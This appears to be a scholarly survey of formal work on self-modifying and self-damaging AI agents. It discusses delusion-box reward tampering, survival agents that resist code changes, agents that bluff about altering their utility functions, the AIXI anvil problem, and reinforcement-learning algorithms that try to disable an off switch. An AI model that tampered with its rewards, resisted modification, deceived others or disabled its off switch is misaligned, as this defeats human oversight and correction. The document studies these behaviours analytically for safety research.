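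| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ per step without the box, it will use the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3. The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal, so if it could fake the goal in one step and needs four steps to actually achieve it, a probability of 1/8 is enough.

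The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it can't learn anything about the outside world from the box. It learns the most from observations it can't predict, and an observation it has programmed itself gives it no new information. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

Theorem 16 covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs, so the delusion box does not contradict it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic chess program would not set its own utility to 1, but it might still tamper with the chessboard program to receive high rewards without winning.

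Hibbard suggests calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, an agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the current state of a switch that it can observe. If it watches the switch, it can predict the next state on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it keeps using a delusion box, which alters its observations, it can't follow the switch and averages 0.5, so the agent leaves its observations unaltered.

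Hibbard shows this only for two examples. The designer must also be able to describe the right feature of the world before the agent has learned its model of the world. Once an agent has an accurate model of a deterministic world, it can predict everything without observing, so this kind of utility function gives it no reason to keep observing.

### The survival agent

So far, the agents with a delusion box have nothing to lose by using it. Ring and Orseau then store the agent's code in the environment, which can read and overwrite it. A separate device runs the stored code. At each step, the agent outputs a program for the box, an action on the world and a proposed version of its own code for the next step. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run. An agent can now die, meaning that its code can change so much that it no longer pursues its utility.

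A fifth agent, the survival agent, serves as a comparison for the other four. It gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is unchanged from the start and 0 otherwise. In a simple case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves just like the survival agent. The only alternative to the agent's original code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0. The original code sets the box to give a reward of 1, so the agent receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, and its utility is the same as the survival agent's.

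Ring and Orseau take this to mean, more generally, that reinforcement-learning agents in the real world could behave like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. This would somewhat support the ability thesis, because such an agent would act to protect its own machinery whatever its designer had originally rewarded.

But an agent that preserves its code may not preserve its abilities. The survival agent would refuse an upgrade that made it more capable, because the upgrade would change its code. It also would not avoid losing an arm unless the loss put its code at risk. The survival agent matches the reinforcement-learning agent only when the simpleton is the sole alternative. If the environment offered a third program that also kept the reward at 1, the reinforcement-learning agent would be indifferent to being replaced by it, while the survival agent would resist.

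A survival agent can also end up with fewer options than it needs. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. After enough experience, the agent will never take action 0 again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful.

The other agents are harder to treat as agents that only seek survival. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can't watch for danger while using the box, because the box replaces what they observe. A goal-seeking agent might seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before it uses the box. The knowledge-seeking agent must survive to learn, but survival alone gives it no utility, so it keeps investigating the world.

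### Changing a utility function to deter blackmail

In Ring and Orseau's model, the environment can read the agent's code. An agent may benefit from this if other agents read its code and treat it differently as a result. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to lead to better outcomes, judged by its current function. An agent will usually expect this only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

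Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes do better by the standard of its old utility function if it changes that function, because someone else responds to the change. In these situations, the change is itself part of the best behaviour, so the agent can't get the same benefit by keeping the old function and just behaving differently.

In one of their examples, a blackmailer can threaten to wreck the breakable robot before it starts work unless it promises him 2 of the 3 it would earn. The robot would pay, because it would keep 1 by paying and get 0 by refusing. The blackmailer therefore makes the threat, and the robot ends up with 1.

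Suppose the robot can first make a visible change to its utility function, without using up a step, so that paying a blackmailer counts as −100. It would then refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this has little reason to threaten it. Even if there is a 0.1 chance that he makes the threat and carries it out, the robot's expected earnings are 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, so the robot should make the change according to its original function.

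If the blackmailer does make the threat, though, the robot refuses to pay and earns 0, whereas its original policy would have paid and kept 1. Theorem 16 rules out this kind of outcome, but it assumes that what the agent observes next doesn't depend on how it modifies itself. Here the modification makes a threat less likely, so the theorem doesn't apply. Hibbard's proof doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program.

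A defender of the theorem might count the visible change as an action on the world. The robot could then announce a new utility function while secretly keeping the old one. If the announcement deterred the blackmailer just as well, the robot's expected utility would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, slightly higher than if it really changed. Theorem 16 would apply again, and the robot would bluff. The exception therefore depends on others being able to tell a real change from a fake one.

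Miller and colleagues discuss the possibility that an agent might really change its utility function but first hide a virus near its code that will later change it back. After the change, the agent won't want to change back, so it will spend resources looking for such a virus. Others may still worry that it will revert, which makes the change less useful for gaining their trust.

Omohundro's other two exceptions also break the theorem's assumptions. An agent that values having a certain kind of utility function rewards or punishes modifications themselves. If a shorter function frees up memory that the agent can use in the world, the agent's observations may depend on which function it has chosen.

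Strategic changes can also go wrong. Miller and colleagues consider two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. An agent that changes itself to hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two agents that both make this change will get nothing. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a more cooperative example, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts and can make deals more easily.

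A series of changes can even reverse an agent's original goal, though each change is an improvement by the utility function the agent has at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine one agent that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To secure an alliance, both adopt a utility function that weights the two equally. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared function, the extra thumbtacks more than make up for the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the agent that originally wanted paperclips now wants to get rid of them.

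The first agent could have prevented this by making itself strongly averse to any further change that was bad by its original utility function. But an ally would trust the agent less if that aversion made it easier for the agent to drop its new concern for thumbtacks.

### Which utility function to attribute

If an agent's built-in utility function changes partway through its life, an observer can attribute to it the first function, the later one, or a single function over whole histories. Suppose a robot could spend its first step rewriting its utility function but chooses to WORK instead. A fault it did not foresee then rewrites the function, and the robot rests for the last two steps. Total earnings explain only the work and the new function explains only the resting, so each makes the robot's other behavior look like a mistake.

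A single function can explain all three steps. It could assign 1 to each step of WORK before the change and a positive value *r* to each step of REST after it. The robot would have got 2*r* by rewriting its function at the first step, and it expected to get 3 by working throughout, so the function fits this robot if *r* is at most 1.5. If *r* is at least 1.5, the same kind of function fits a robot that rewrites itself at the first step and then rests.

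Neither of these functions is trivial, because each predicts whether the robot would make the rewrite at other rates of pay for WORK. But the observer had to include the change itself in the utility function, which the assumptions of Theorem 16 do not allow.

Every hedonistic agent can be described as having a utility function that never changes, provided its history records modifications. Such an agent scores each step by the function it has just chosen. That choice is part of the recorded history, so the sum of the scores is a fixed function of that history. Miller and colleagues take a similar view of an agent that tampers with the memory in which it stores its progress towards a goal. They argue that its goal was always to maximise the number in that memory, and that we were wrong about what the goal was.

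The best attribution depends on what the observer wants to predict. The later function is enough to predict what the robot will do next. To predict whether it would have accepted an offer to change its function, the observer needs either the first function and the robot's way of evaluating changes, or the single function with the right value of *r*. An observer who sees only the last two steps can't work out *r*, because the robot rests after the change whenever *r* is positive.

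## Agents that damage themselves through ignorance or error

Suppose the breakable robot assigns probability p to someone having offered it 10 for choosing BREAK at the first step, and wrongly assumes that it could still work afterwards. It then values trying BREAK at 10p + 2 and working throughout at 3, so it breaks itself if p is more than 0.1. A robot that knew BREAK would leave it unable to work would value BREAK at only 10p, so it would break itself only if p were more than 0.3. When p is between 0.1 and 0.3, the robot breaks itself only because it wrongly believes it could still work afterwards.

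Total earnings can still serve as this robot's utility function, as long as the observer also attributes the false belief to it. The damage is a mistake by the robot's own standard, whereas the robots in earlier examples chose damage because it increased their total earnings. A robot can also break itself while testing an action whose effects it doesn't know, or because it fails to pick the action that is best by its own standard.

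### The anvil problem

AIXI, the ideal learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has no model of itself at all. It represents each possible environment ν as a program that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. It then follows the policy π with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect there. A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As observations arrive, programs that predicted them badly lose weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem.

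According to *Anvil Problem*, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". He reasoned that AIXI can't conceive of an event in the world changing its own computations. This is because every program AIXI considers receives the actions from outside. AIXI's formula also assumes that it will keep choosing the best action until the end.

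AIXI can't fix this by adding a program that contains AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the same problem arises when two AIXI agents meet. Each agent's real environment contains the other agent, so neither agent's real environment is among those it considers.

However, AIXI can represent many of the effects of damage. One of its programs might produce rest in response to every command after BREAK. This program would predict the right rewards for a robot with either a burnt-out motor or a wiped program. AIXI can also assign probability to its observations ending, which some theorists interpret as death.

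AIXI lacks an ordinary reason to expect such effects in advance. A person who has seen crushed computers stop working can infer that her own computer would stop too. AIXI doesn't treat its choices as the output of a computer, so a program in which crushing one particular machine cuts off AIXI's commands needs an extra rule. The rule makes the program longer, so AIXI gives the program less weight until AIXI has evidence for it. Whether AIXI would drop the anvil therefore depends on its weights and its experience, and Yudkowsky's claim is an informal argument rather than a theorem.

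Until the anvil lands, an observer can exactly describe the machine as maximising expected reward under AIXI's beliefs. Whether that description still holds afterwards depends on the damage. If the machine can only rest, it holds trivially, because resting is the best the machine can do. If the blow leaves the machine acting at random, the observer needs a new description, because AIXI's policy would have kept choosing well.

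### Defences of AIXI

One defence is that the right rewards could teach AIXI to avoid damage. *The Problem with AIXI* reports Hutter's suggestion that a person could watch AIXI and lower its reward as it starts to lift the anvil. AIXI would then learn to put the anvil down without being hit. But this wouldn't change its belief that damage to its body can't corrupt its memory. Learning that lifting anvils lowers its reward might not protect it from dangers that look quite different.

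Defenders of AIXI also point out that any learner may not know an anvil is dangerous before trying it, and that children often don't. People who believed in an immaterial soul still avoided blows to the head, so a false theory of oneself need not be fatal. But people have pain and warnings from others, which AIXI would have to get through its observations and rewards.

A third defence changes how AIXI treats actions that it would not have chosen. Suppose engineers attach an electrode to a robot that runs a good approximation of AIXI. Whenever the electrode is on, the robot rests, although its program would have chosen WORK. The usual definition takes the recorded actions as given, even if AIXI would not have chosen them, so the robot learns what resting leads to but nothing about the electrode.

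In the alternative definition, the robot recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step and compares this with what it saw itself do. It can then learn that WORK fails to produce work when the electrode is on. After enough harmless tampering, it could infer that crushing its computer would permanently interfere with its actions. *Anvil Problem* mentions the argument that such a redefinition might solve the problem in practice. The robot would still not believe that its choices come from its computer, but it would have a reason to protect the computer.

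### Predicting one's own actions

A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to let it predict its own actions along with everything else. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It treats actions and observations as a single sequence and predicts both with the same weighted mixture of programs.

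Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which world it is in. Suppose a robot considers two worlds equally likely. In the first, BREAK is harmless and robots like it choose BREAK with probability 0.9. In the second, BREAK is fatal and they choose it with probability 0.1. When ordinary AIXI evaluates BREAK, it gives each world a probability of 1/2. Joint AIXI gives the first world a probability of 0.9, because robots are more likely to choose BREAK there. An agent that predicts its own actions can thus be more willing to damage itself than one that doesn't.

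Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can also fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and gets a reward equal to its choice. For some action sequences, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero. For ordinary AIXI, this probability stays above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are, so its predictions become increasingly reliable.

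This result is limited because no program can generate the sequences of actions that cause the failure. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst possible actions, and they acknowledge that joint AIXI might never choose them. They also prove that a version that rescales its predictions, so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1, learns to predict any deterministic computable environment. This holds whatever the agent does, as long as the interaction goes on forever. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an anvil that ends the interaction, and neither theorem shows whether the agent would drop the anvil on itself.

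Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. The environments it considers are machines that can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that may themselves consult it. With this oracle, reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than those environments, so they can contain agents like itself. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how reflective AIXI would treat improvements to its own program.

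Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It chooses the action that looks best given its predictions of what it will do later. Unlike AIXI, it can give some weight to a policy that rests forever after BREAK, so it can foresee that breaking would change its later choices.

### Whisky and gold

Much simpler learning programs can make a similar mistake. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent walks towards some gold and can drink whisky on the way. Drinking earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the gold. They found that Sarsa, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, accounted for this effect, while another algorithm, Q-learning, ignored it.

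In a two-step version, the agent first chooses whether to drink for a reward of 5 or walk past. At the second step, one of two moves reaches the gold, worth 50, and the other earns nothing. If the agent drank, there is a 0.9 chance that a random move replaces its choice, so even if it chooses the move that leads to the gold, it gets there with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

| | Drink | Walk past |
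|---|---|---|
| What the agent can really expect | 32.5 | 50 |
| Q-learning's estimate | 55 | 50 |

Q-learning estimates the value of an action by adding the reward to the value of the best action at the next step. This assumes the agent will be able to take that best action, so Q-learning selects the whisky. The usual version of Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, drunk or sober, so it learns the figure of 32.5.

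Leike and colleagues suggested that the difference was between on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, which estimate the value of the policy they are following, and off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of a different one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation doesn't work in general. It extends the standard Markov decision process with a function that gives the probability that each action is actually carried out, given the state and the agent's policy. The function can represent the effects of whisky, a damaged motor or a human supervisor who overrides the agent.

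| Algorithm | On-policy? | Allows for changes to the current action? | Allows for changes to later actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | No |
| Sarsa, using the next action its policy chooses | Yes | No | No |
| Sarsa, using the next action that really happens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, so they take every effect of a modification into account. The two versions of Sarsa are the same algorithm when nothing modifies the agent's actions, but they respond differently to whisky. Langlois and Everitt's experiments with the algorithms agreed with their theory.

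They prove that the policy Q-learning aims at is exactly optimal for the same world without any modifications. An observer can therefore attribute to a trained Q-learning agent the right rewards and a false belief that nothing can interfere with its actions. The agent keeps acting on this belief however often whisky has disrupted its walk, whereas AIXI could change its estimate of whisky's effects after seeing them.

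Ignoring modifications can also be useful, because it leaves an agent with no incentive to disable its off switch. An agent that accounts for modifications may disable the switch to earn more reward. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the version of Sarsa that uses the action actually executed tries to disable the switch. A designer who chooses Q-learning to prevent this also gets an agent that doesn't avoid damaging itself.

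### Traps and exploration

Yudkowsky argues that AIXI would drop the anvil out of curiosity, but AIXI may not be curious enough to do so. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI doesn't explore enough to overcome the bias in its initial weights, and that some choices of weights make it misbehave drastically.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 at every step, forever, and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its total discounted reward is 5. Pulling a lever might raise the reward to 1 at every step from then on, for a total of 10, or it might destroy the robot, for a total of 0. A robot that maximises expected reward will pull the lever only if it thinks the good outcome is more likely than not. If it is wrongly pessimistic, it will never pull the lever, so it won't discover its mistake.

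Destruction here is a trap, a condition the agent can't escape. Much work on reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, so there are no traps and it can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption and ask what happens to an agent that explores enough to learn any environment.

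An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the reward it can expect and the most it could expect from its present position shrinks to zero. Because the comparison starts from the agent's present position, an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet the definition. Once the breakable robot has broken itself, it can't earn anything under any policy, so the gap is zero and the robot counts as optimal.

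Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen to such an agent or become inaccessible to it. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to recognisable situations in which some computable policy would have at least a fixed chance of causing the event within a fixed number of steps. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will eventually be either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated.

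The theorem holds because the agent has to keep trying everything. No matter how many times pulling the lever has given no reward, some computable world fits all the evidence so far and gives high rewards forever after the next pull. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every such world can therefore never stop testing the lever. If each test has a 0.01 chance of destroying the robot, it survives 100 tests with probability 0.37 and 1,000 tests with probability 0.00004. The tests may become very rare, so destruction could take a long time.

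Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum possible. Without this assumption, an agent already getting nearly maximal rewards could stop exploring, because no other environment could offer it much more. They add that their results apply to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even where the assumption fails.

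Incapacitation is a broad category. If someone removed the breakable robot's BREAK action, the theorem would count the robot as incapacitated, although it could still work and rest as before and by most measures would have lost very little ability. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person or an autopilot, by contrast, can lose the power to destroy itself only by losing a great deal of other power. They mention that mental hospitals recognise that even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

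An exploring agent is hard to describe as maximising expected reward, because exploring can lower the reward it expects. An agent using Thompson sampling picks a possible environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. A robot using this method will sometimes pull the lever even if it thinks doing so would probably be fatal. Because its policy is random, no combination of belief and goal makes that policy the only optimal one. An agent using another method, BayesExp, switches between seeking reward and seeking information. An observer could attribute a separate utility function to each phase, or a single one that covers both, but total reward alone doesn't explain what the agent does while exploring.

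Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But it gives up the guarantee of becoming optimal in every environment, because if the mentor never pulls a lever, Mentee may never learn that the lever was worth pulling.

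### Choices that are slightly wrong

An agent that knows what its actions do may still choose badly. A perfect maximiser that correctly predicts the effects of its modifications never makes one that leaves it worse off by its original utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent falls slightly short of this ideal. They consider four kinds of imperfection:

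- The agent makes choices whose total value is up to ε below the best available.
- Its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
- Its probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε.
- It discounts the future too steeply.

Only an agent with the first imperfection can get steadily worse by modifying itself. Suppose each step has a utility between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ. If the agent starts out within ε of the best total, then by step t its expected loss from that point on can be as large as

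min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

where 1/(1 − γ) is everything the agent could have had. The formula comes from discounting. From the point of view of the first step, a loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ. The agent may therefore accept a change that will be disastrous later, because the disaster looks small from where it stands.

Suppose a robot runs forever and earns 1 for each step of WORK, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so its future is worth at most 10. Its choices at the start can be worth up to 0.5 less than the best ones. It adopts a series of policies, each specifying the next, under which it works for 29 steps and then rests forever.

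| Step | What the robot loses from then on | Most that the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 3.49 | 3.70 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |

Measured from the first step, the plan falls less than 0.5 short of the best, so it is within the permitted error. But measured from step 30, the robot loses everything. The figures would be the same if it burnt out its motor at step 30 instead of rewriting its program. A robot that stayed within 0.5 of the best at *every* step could never lose more than 0.5 from any step onward. With steeper discounting (γ = 0.5) and the same permitted error as a share of the maximum, the robot could stop working even sooner, after only 5 steps.

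The formula also covers only averages. Suppose the robot's policy is to rest forever if a particular observation arrives at the first step and to work forever otherwise. If that observation has a probability of 0.05, this policy lowers the robot's average earnings by 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, which is within the permitted error. But if the observation arrives, the robot loses all its later earnings.

The other imperfections can be harmful too, but their harm doesn't grow in this way. The next table gives the formulas of Tětek and colleagues for γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01.

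| Imperfection | Most it can lose from step 1 on | Most it can lose from step 67 on |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.01 below the best total | 0.01 | 10 |
| Utilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The agent that chooses imperfectly starts with the smallest possible loss and ends with the largest. The other two agents choose optimally by their own utilities and probabilities, so they never accept a modification that looks harmful by that standard. Agents that discount too steeply avoid this deterioration for the same reason. An observer can accurately describe the last three as maximising expected utility by attributing to them the utilities, probabilities or discount factor they actually use.

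No such description automatically carries over for the agent that chooses imperfectly. An observer can say at the start that the agent comes within 0.5 of maximising its earnings, but can predict almost nothing from this about what it will do at step 30. The observer could describe the robot in the example as valuing work for 29 steps and rest after that, but only after learning what its errors had led to.

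These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline like this. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. They also point out that the decline doesn't matter to someone who cares less about later steps, because the total loss measured from the first step is still at most ε. It matters if the designer cares about the distant future and used discounting only to make the calculations manageable. Telling the agent that it is imperfect might not help, since it could make the same kind of errors when reasoning about its imperfection.

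### Improvements that prevent later learning

A series of self-modifications can also damage an agent even when each one is an improvement by its current utility function. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider an agent that learns from examples and can change how it learns. It makes a change if and only if it can prove that the change would immediately raise its utility.

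Suppose a robot is learning which parts of a corridor are slippery, and at first it considers only hypotheses with a single slippery stretch. For any labelling of two positions as slippery or dry, some hypothesis of this kind fits. But none fits three positions that are, in order, slippery, dry and slippery. The VC dimension of a set of hypotheses is the largest number of positions for which every labelling can be fitted, which here is 2. Allowing k separate stretches raises it to 2k. With ten stretches, the robot can fit any labels on 20 positions, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will be right about the rest of the corridor.

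Wang and colleagues prove that such an agent keeps a particular learning guarantee if and only if a single finite limit applies to the VC dimension of every set of hypotheses that its modifications could lead to. The guarantee is that, whatever process generates the examples, some fixed number of them is enough for the agent to get close to the lowest error its hypotheses allow, with high probability. The standard theorems of learning theory still apply if this limit on VC dimension exists, but otherwise the number of examples needed can grow without bound.

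An agent can lose the guarantee by always following its utility function. Wang and colleagues show this for a utility function that never falls when the agent fits its existing data better and that gives at least a small bonus for a higher VC dimension. If the agent can always find a change that raises the VC dimension and fits the data, it will keep making such changes. This result is less surprising because the bonus directly rewards the increases in VC dimension that do the damage. But Wang and colleagues note that an agent without the bonus can also lose the guarantee if nothing limits the VC dimension. Losing the guarantee doesn't mean that the agent will fail on any particular task, because the guarantee covers every possible source of data, including the most difficult.

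The utility function correctly predicts every change this agent makes. The agent harms its later learning because it considers only the immediate gain, and an agent that foresaw the harm might reject the same changes. Whether the original agent loses ability depends on the measure, because it can represent more hypotheses after every change but becomes less able to learn reliably from a limited number of examples.

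To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose that the agent accept a change only if it passes two tests. The new hypothesis must do better than the old one by a set margin on examples the agent did not train on, and it must belong to a family whose VC dimension is below a limit fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the agent's true error by at least some amount τ. Since the error is between 0 and 1, the agent can make at most 1/τ changes, or 100 if τ is 0.01. In their simulations, an agent using both tests made a few early changes and then stopped. Agents without the tests kept changing their hypotheses and made larger errors on new data as the hypotheses became more complex.

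## Finding the agent inside an arbitrary program

Every agent discussed so far came with a list of its possible actions and observations, but an observer who has only a program has no such list. Suppose someone simulates the breakable robot and its warehouse on a computer and gives an observer the code. The program stores the floor, the shelves, and the robot's motor and controller as numbers, which it updates at each tick. None of these numbers is labeled "action" or "observation". AIXI avoids this difficulty because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent of its kind interacts with its environment only in predefined ways.

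Before the observer can attribute a utility function to the robot, they must turn part of this program into a policy. This requires deciding which numbers belong to the robot, whether it is still the same robot after it breaks, and what it would have done in situations that never came up. The observer must also decide what the utility function should take as input.

### Where the robot ends

One way to find the agent is to look for its boundary in the statistics of the system. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, in the sense that once we know the blanket's values, the outside gives no further information about the inside. For the robot, the blanket might consist of its sensor readings and motor commands. Andrew Critch bases his account of agents' boundaries on this idea.

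The test excludes some boundaries, such as one that omits a wire through which the floor affects the controller. But several others may pass, including those around the controller, the whole robot, and the robot with its charging station. Damage can also destroy a blanket. For example, if a collision cracks the robot's casing, water from a leaking roof can affect the controller without passing through any sensor.

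In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that an observer must make several choices to judge whether a system is an agent, including where to draw its boundary. They take a standard list of four things a system needs to be an agent, and claim that each depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

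| What an agent needs | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary | Where to draw it | A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world |
| To be the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to use | A wall falls over, but only because a wrecking ball hit it |
| A goal | What counts as really pursuing one | A broken thermostat that always sets 20° fits the goal of setting 20° |
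| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

The thermostat example is the most relevant to self-damage. A broken robot fits the goal of resting as well as the thermostat fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, so the observer needs some further principle to dismiss resting as a meaningless goal. Abel and colleagues mention simplicity and usefulness as candidates.

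The choice of boundary can even determine whether a utility function could predict the robot's behaviour, though the machine itself is unchanged. Abel and colleagues cite an example from Nan Jiang, in which an observer may count a learning program's random number generator as part of the agent or as part of its environment. Suppose the robot draws a random number and chooses BREAK if it is below 0.3 and WORK otherwise. If the generator is part of the agent, the policy is random, so by the theorem of McGregor and colleagues no combination of belief and goal makes it the only optimal policy. If the generator is part of the environment, the number is an observation that the robot receives before it acts, so the policy is deterministic and some combination does make it the only optimal one.

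Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that their view makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system itself. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and reserves agency for systems capable of the highest. But it assumes that information reaches a system from outside through some sensory mechanism, so an observer seems to need a boundary between the system and its surroundings before applying the test.

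*Agency in Physics* (2020) accepts what that objection is meant to avoid. It holds that calling something an agent means describing events while ignoring some of the physical links between them. For example, a gas is compressed because it interacts with another physical system, which might be a person who decides to push a piston or a wind that drives air down a mountainside. Similarly, we say the robot "chooses" BREAK when our description leaves out whatever made its controller send the command.

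It seems acceptable for utility attribution to depend on a frame. An attribution is always an observer's description, and once the frame is fixed, which utility functions fit is a matter of fact. However, two observers with different frames may not be disagreeing about the robot's goals, because they may be describing different policies.

### The agent after the damage

An agent can damage itself only if something that exists afterwards is still the same agent. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, ask which part of a computation gives an agent its identity, and what it means for the agent to live and die. They mention its initial program, its utility function and the weights it puts on future steps as possible answers, but don't choose between them. An observer who is still trying to find the utility function can't use it to identify the agent, and so has to rely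 on the program or the body that runs it.

| What BREAK does | Same body afterwards? | Same program afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns out the motor | Yes | Yes |
| Wipes the program | Yes | No |
| Wipes the program, which a second machine also holds | Yes | Yes, on the second machine |

If the agent is the body, it damages itself in all three cases and rests from then on. If the agent is the program, it dies in the second case, so the resting that follows is not its behaviour and the observer has only one action to explain. In the third case, the program loses one of its two bodies but may still be able to do everything it could do before.

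A policy also specifies what the agent would do on inputs that never arrive, which is hard to determine when damage has made some of them impossible. Suppose the robot works when its sensor reads "intact" and rests when it reads "broken". A collision jams the sensor at "broken" but does no other harm. The robot's policy must still include a response to "intact", but it is unclear what that response is, because the sensor can no longer give that reading.

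The observer can try to find out by editing the simulation, but the answer depends on which part they edit. If they change the light that falls on the sensor, the robot still rests because the sensor is jammed, which suggests that it rests whatever happens. If they instead change the number that the controller reads, the robot works, which suggests that it would like to work but has a false belief about its condition.

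Neither edit is wrong, but the first treats the sensor as part of the robot and the second treats it as part of the world, so the observer's choice of boundary settles the question. An observer who refuses to answer it has another problem, because an attribution that singles out a complete policy must assign every possible observation a nonzero probability. The observer could remove "intact" from the list of possible observations, but then the list would change whenever a sensor failed.

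### What the utility is about

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues against a natural way to define utility for an agent that is part of the physical world, which is to make it depend on the world's complete physical state. He calls this view reductive utility. It holds that an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, that its utility function gives each configuration a number, and that a computer could calculate this number to any accuracy.

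One problem is that agents don't think in terms of particles. If an agent cares about beauty and the world consists of quarks, its utility function would need a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. An agent that is still learning physics could hardly start out with such a function. Observers face another problem, because a complete physical state of the world hardly ever recurs. A function of such states, like a function of whole histories, could therefore fit almost anything the robot did.

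Demski's other objection is that even a simple preference can fail to be a computable function of worlds. Suppose you get a utility of 10 for pressing a button on any day you like, and −10 if you never press it. Each possible world can be written as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 on the day you press the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that calculates the utility of a string can search for the 1 and output 10 when it finds it. But if the string is all zeros, the program searches forever and never outputs −10, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1.

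Demski's alternative draws on the work of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In their framework, probabilities and utilities belong to events, such as "the robot is intact at the end", and there need not be any complete worlds underneath. If two events X and Y can't both happen, the utility of "X or Y" must be

U(X or Y) = [ P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y) ] / [ P(X) + P(Y) ]

Suppose the robot has a 0.3 chance of ending intact with earnings of 3, a 0.1 chance of ending intact with earnings of 1, and no other way of ending intact. If utility equals earnings, we can calculate the utility of ending intact as (0.9 + 0.1)/0.4 = 2.5 without describing any atoms.

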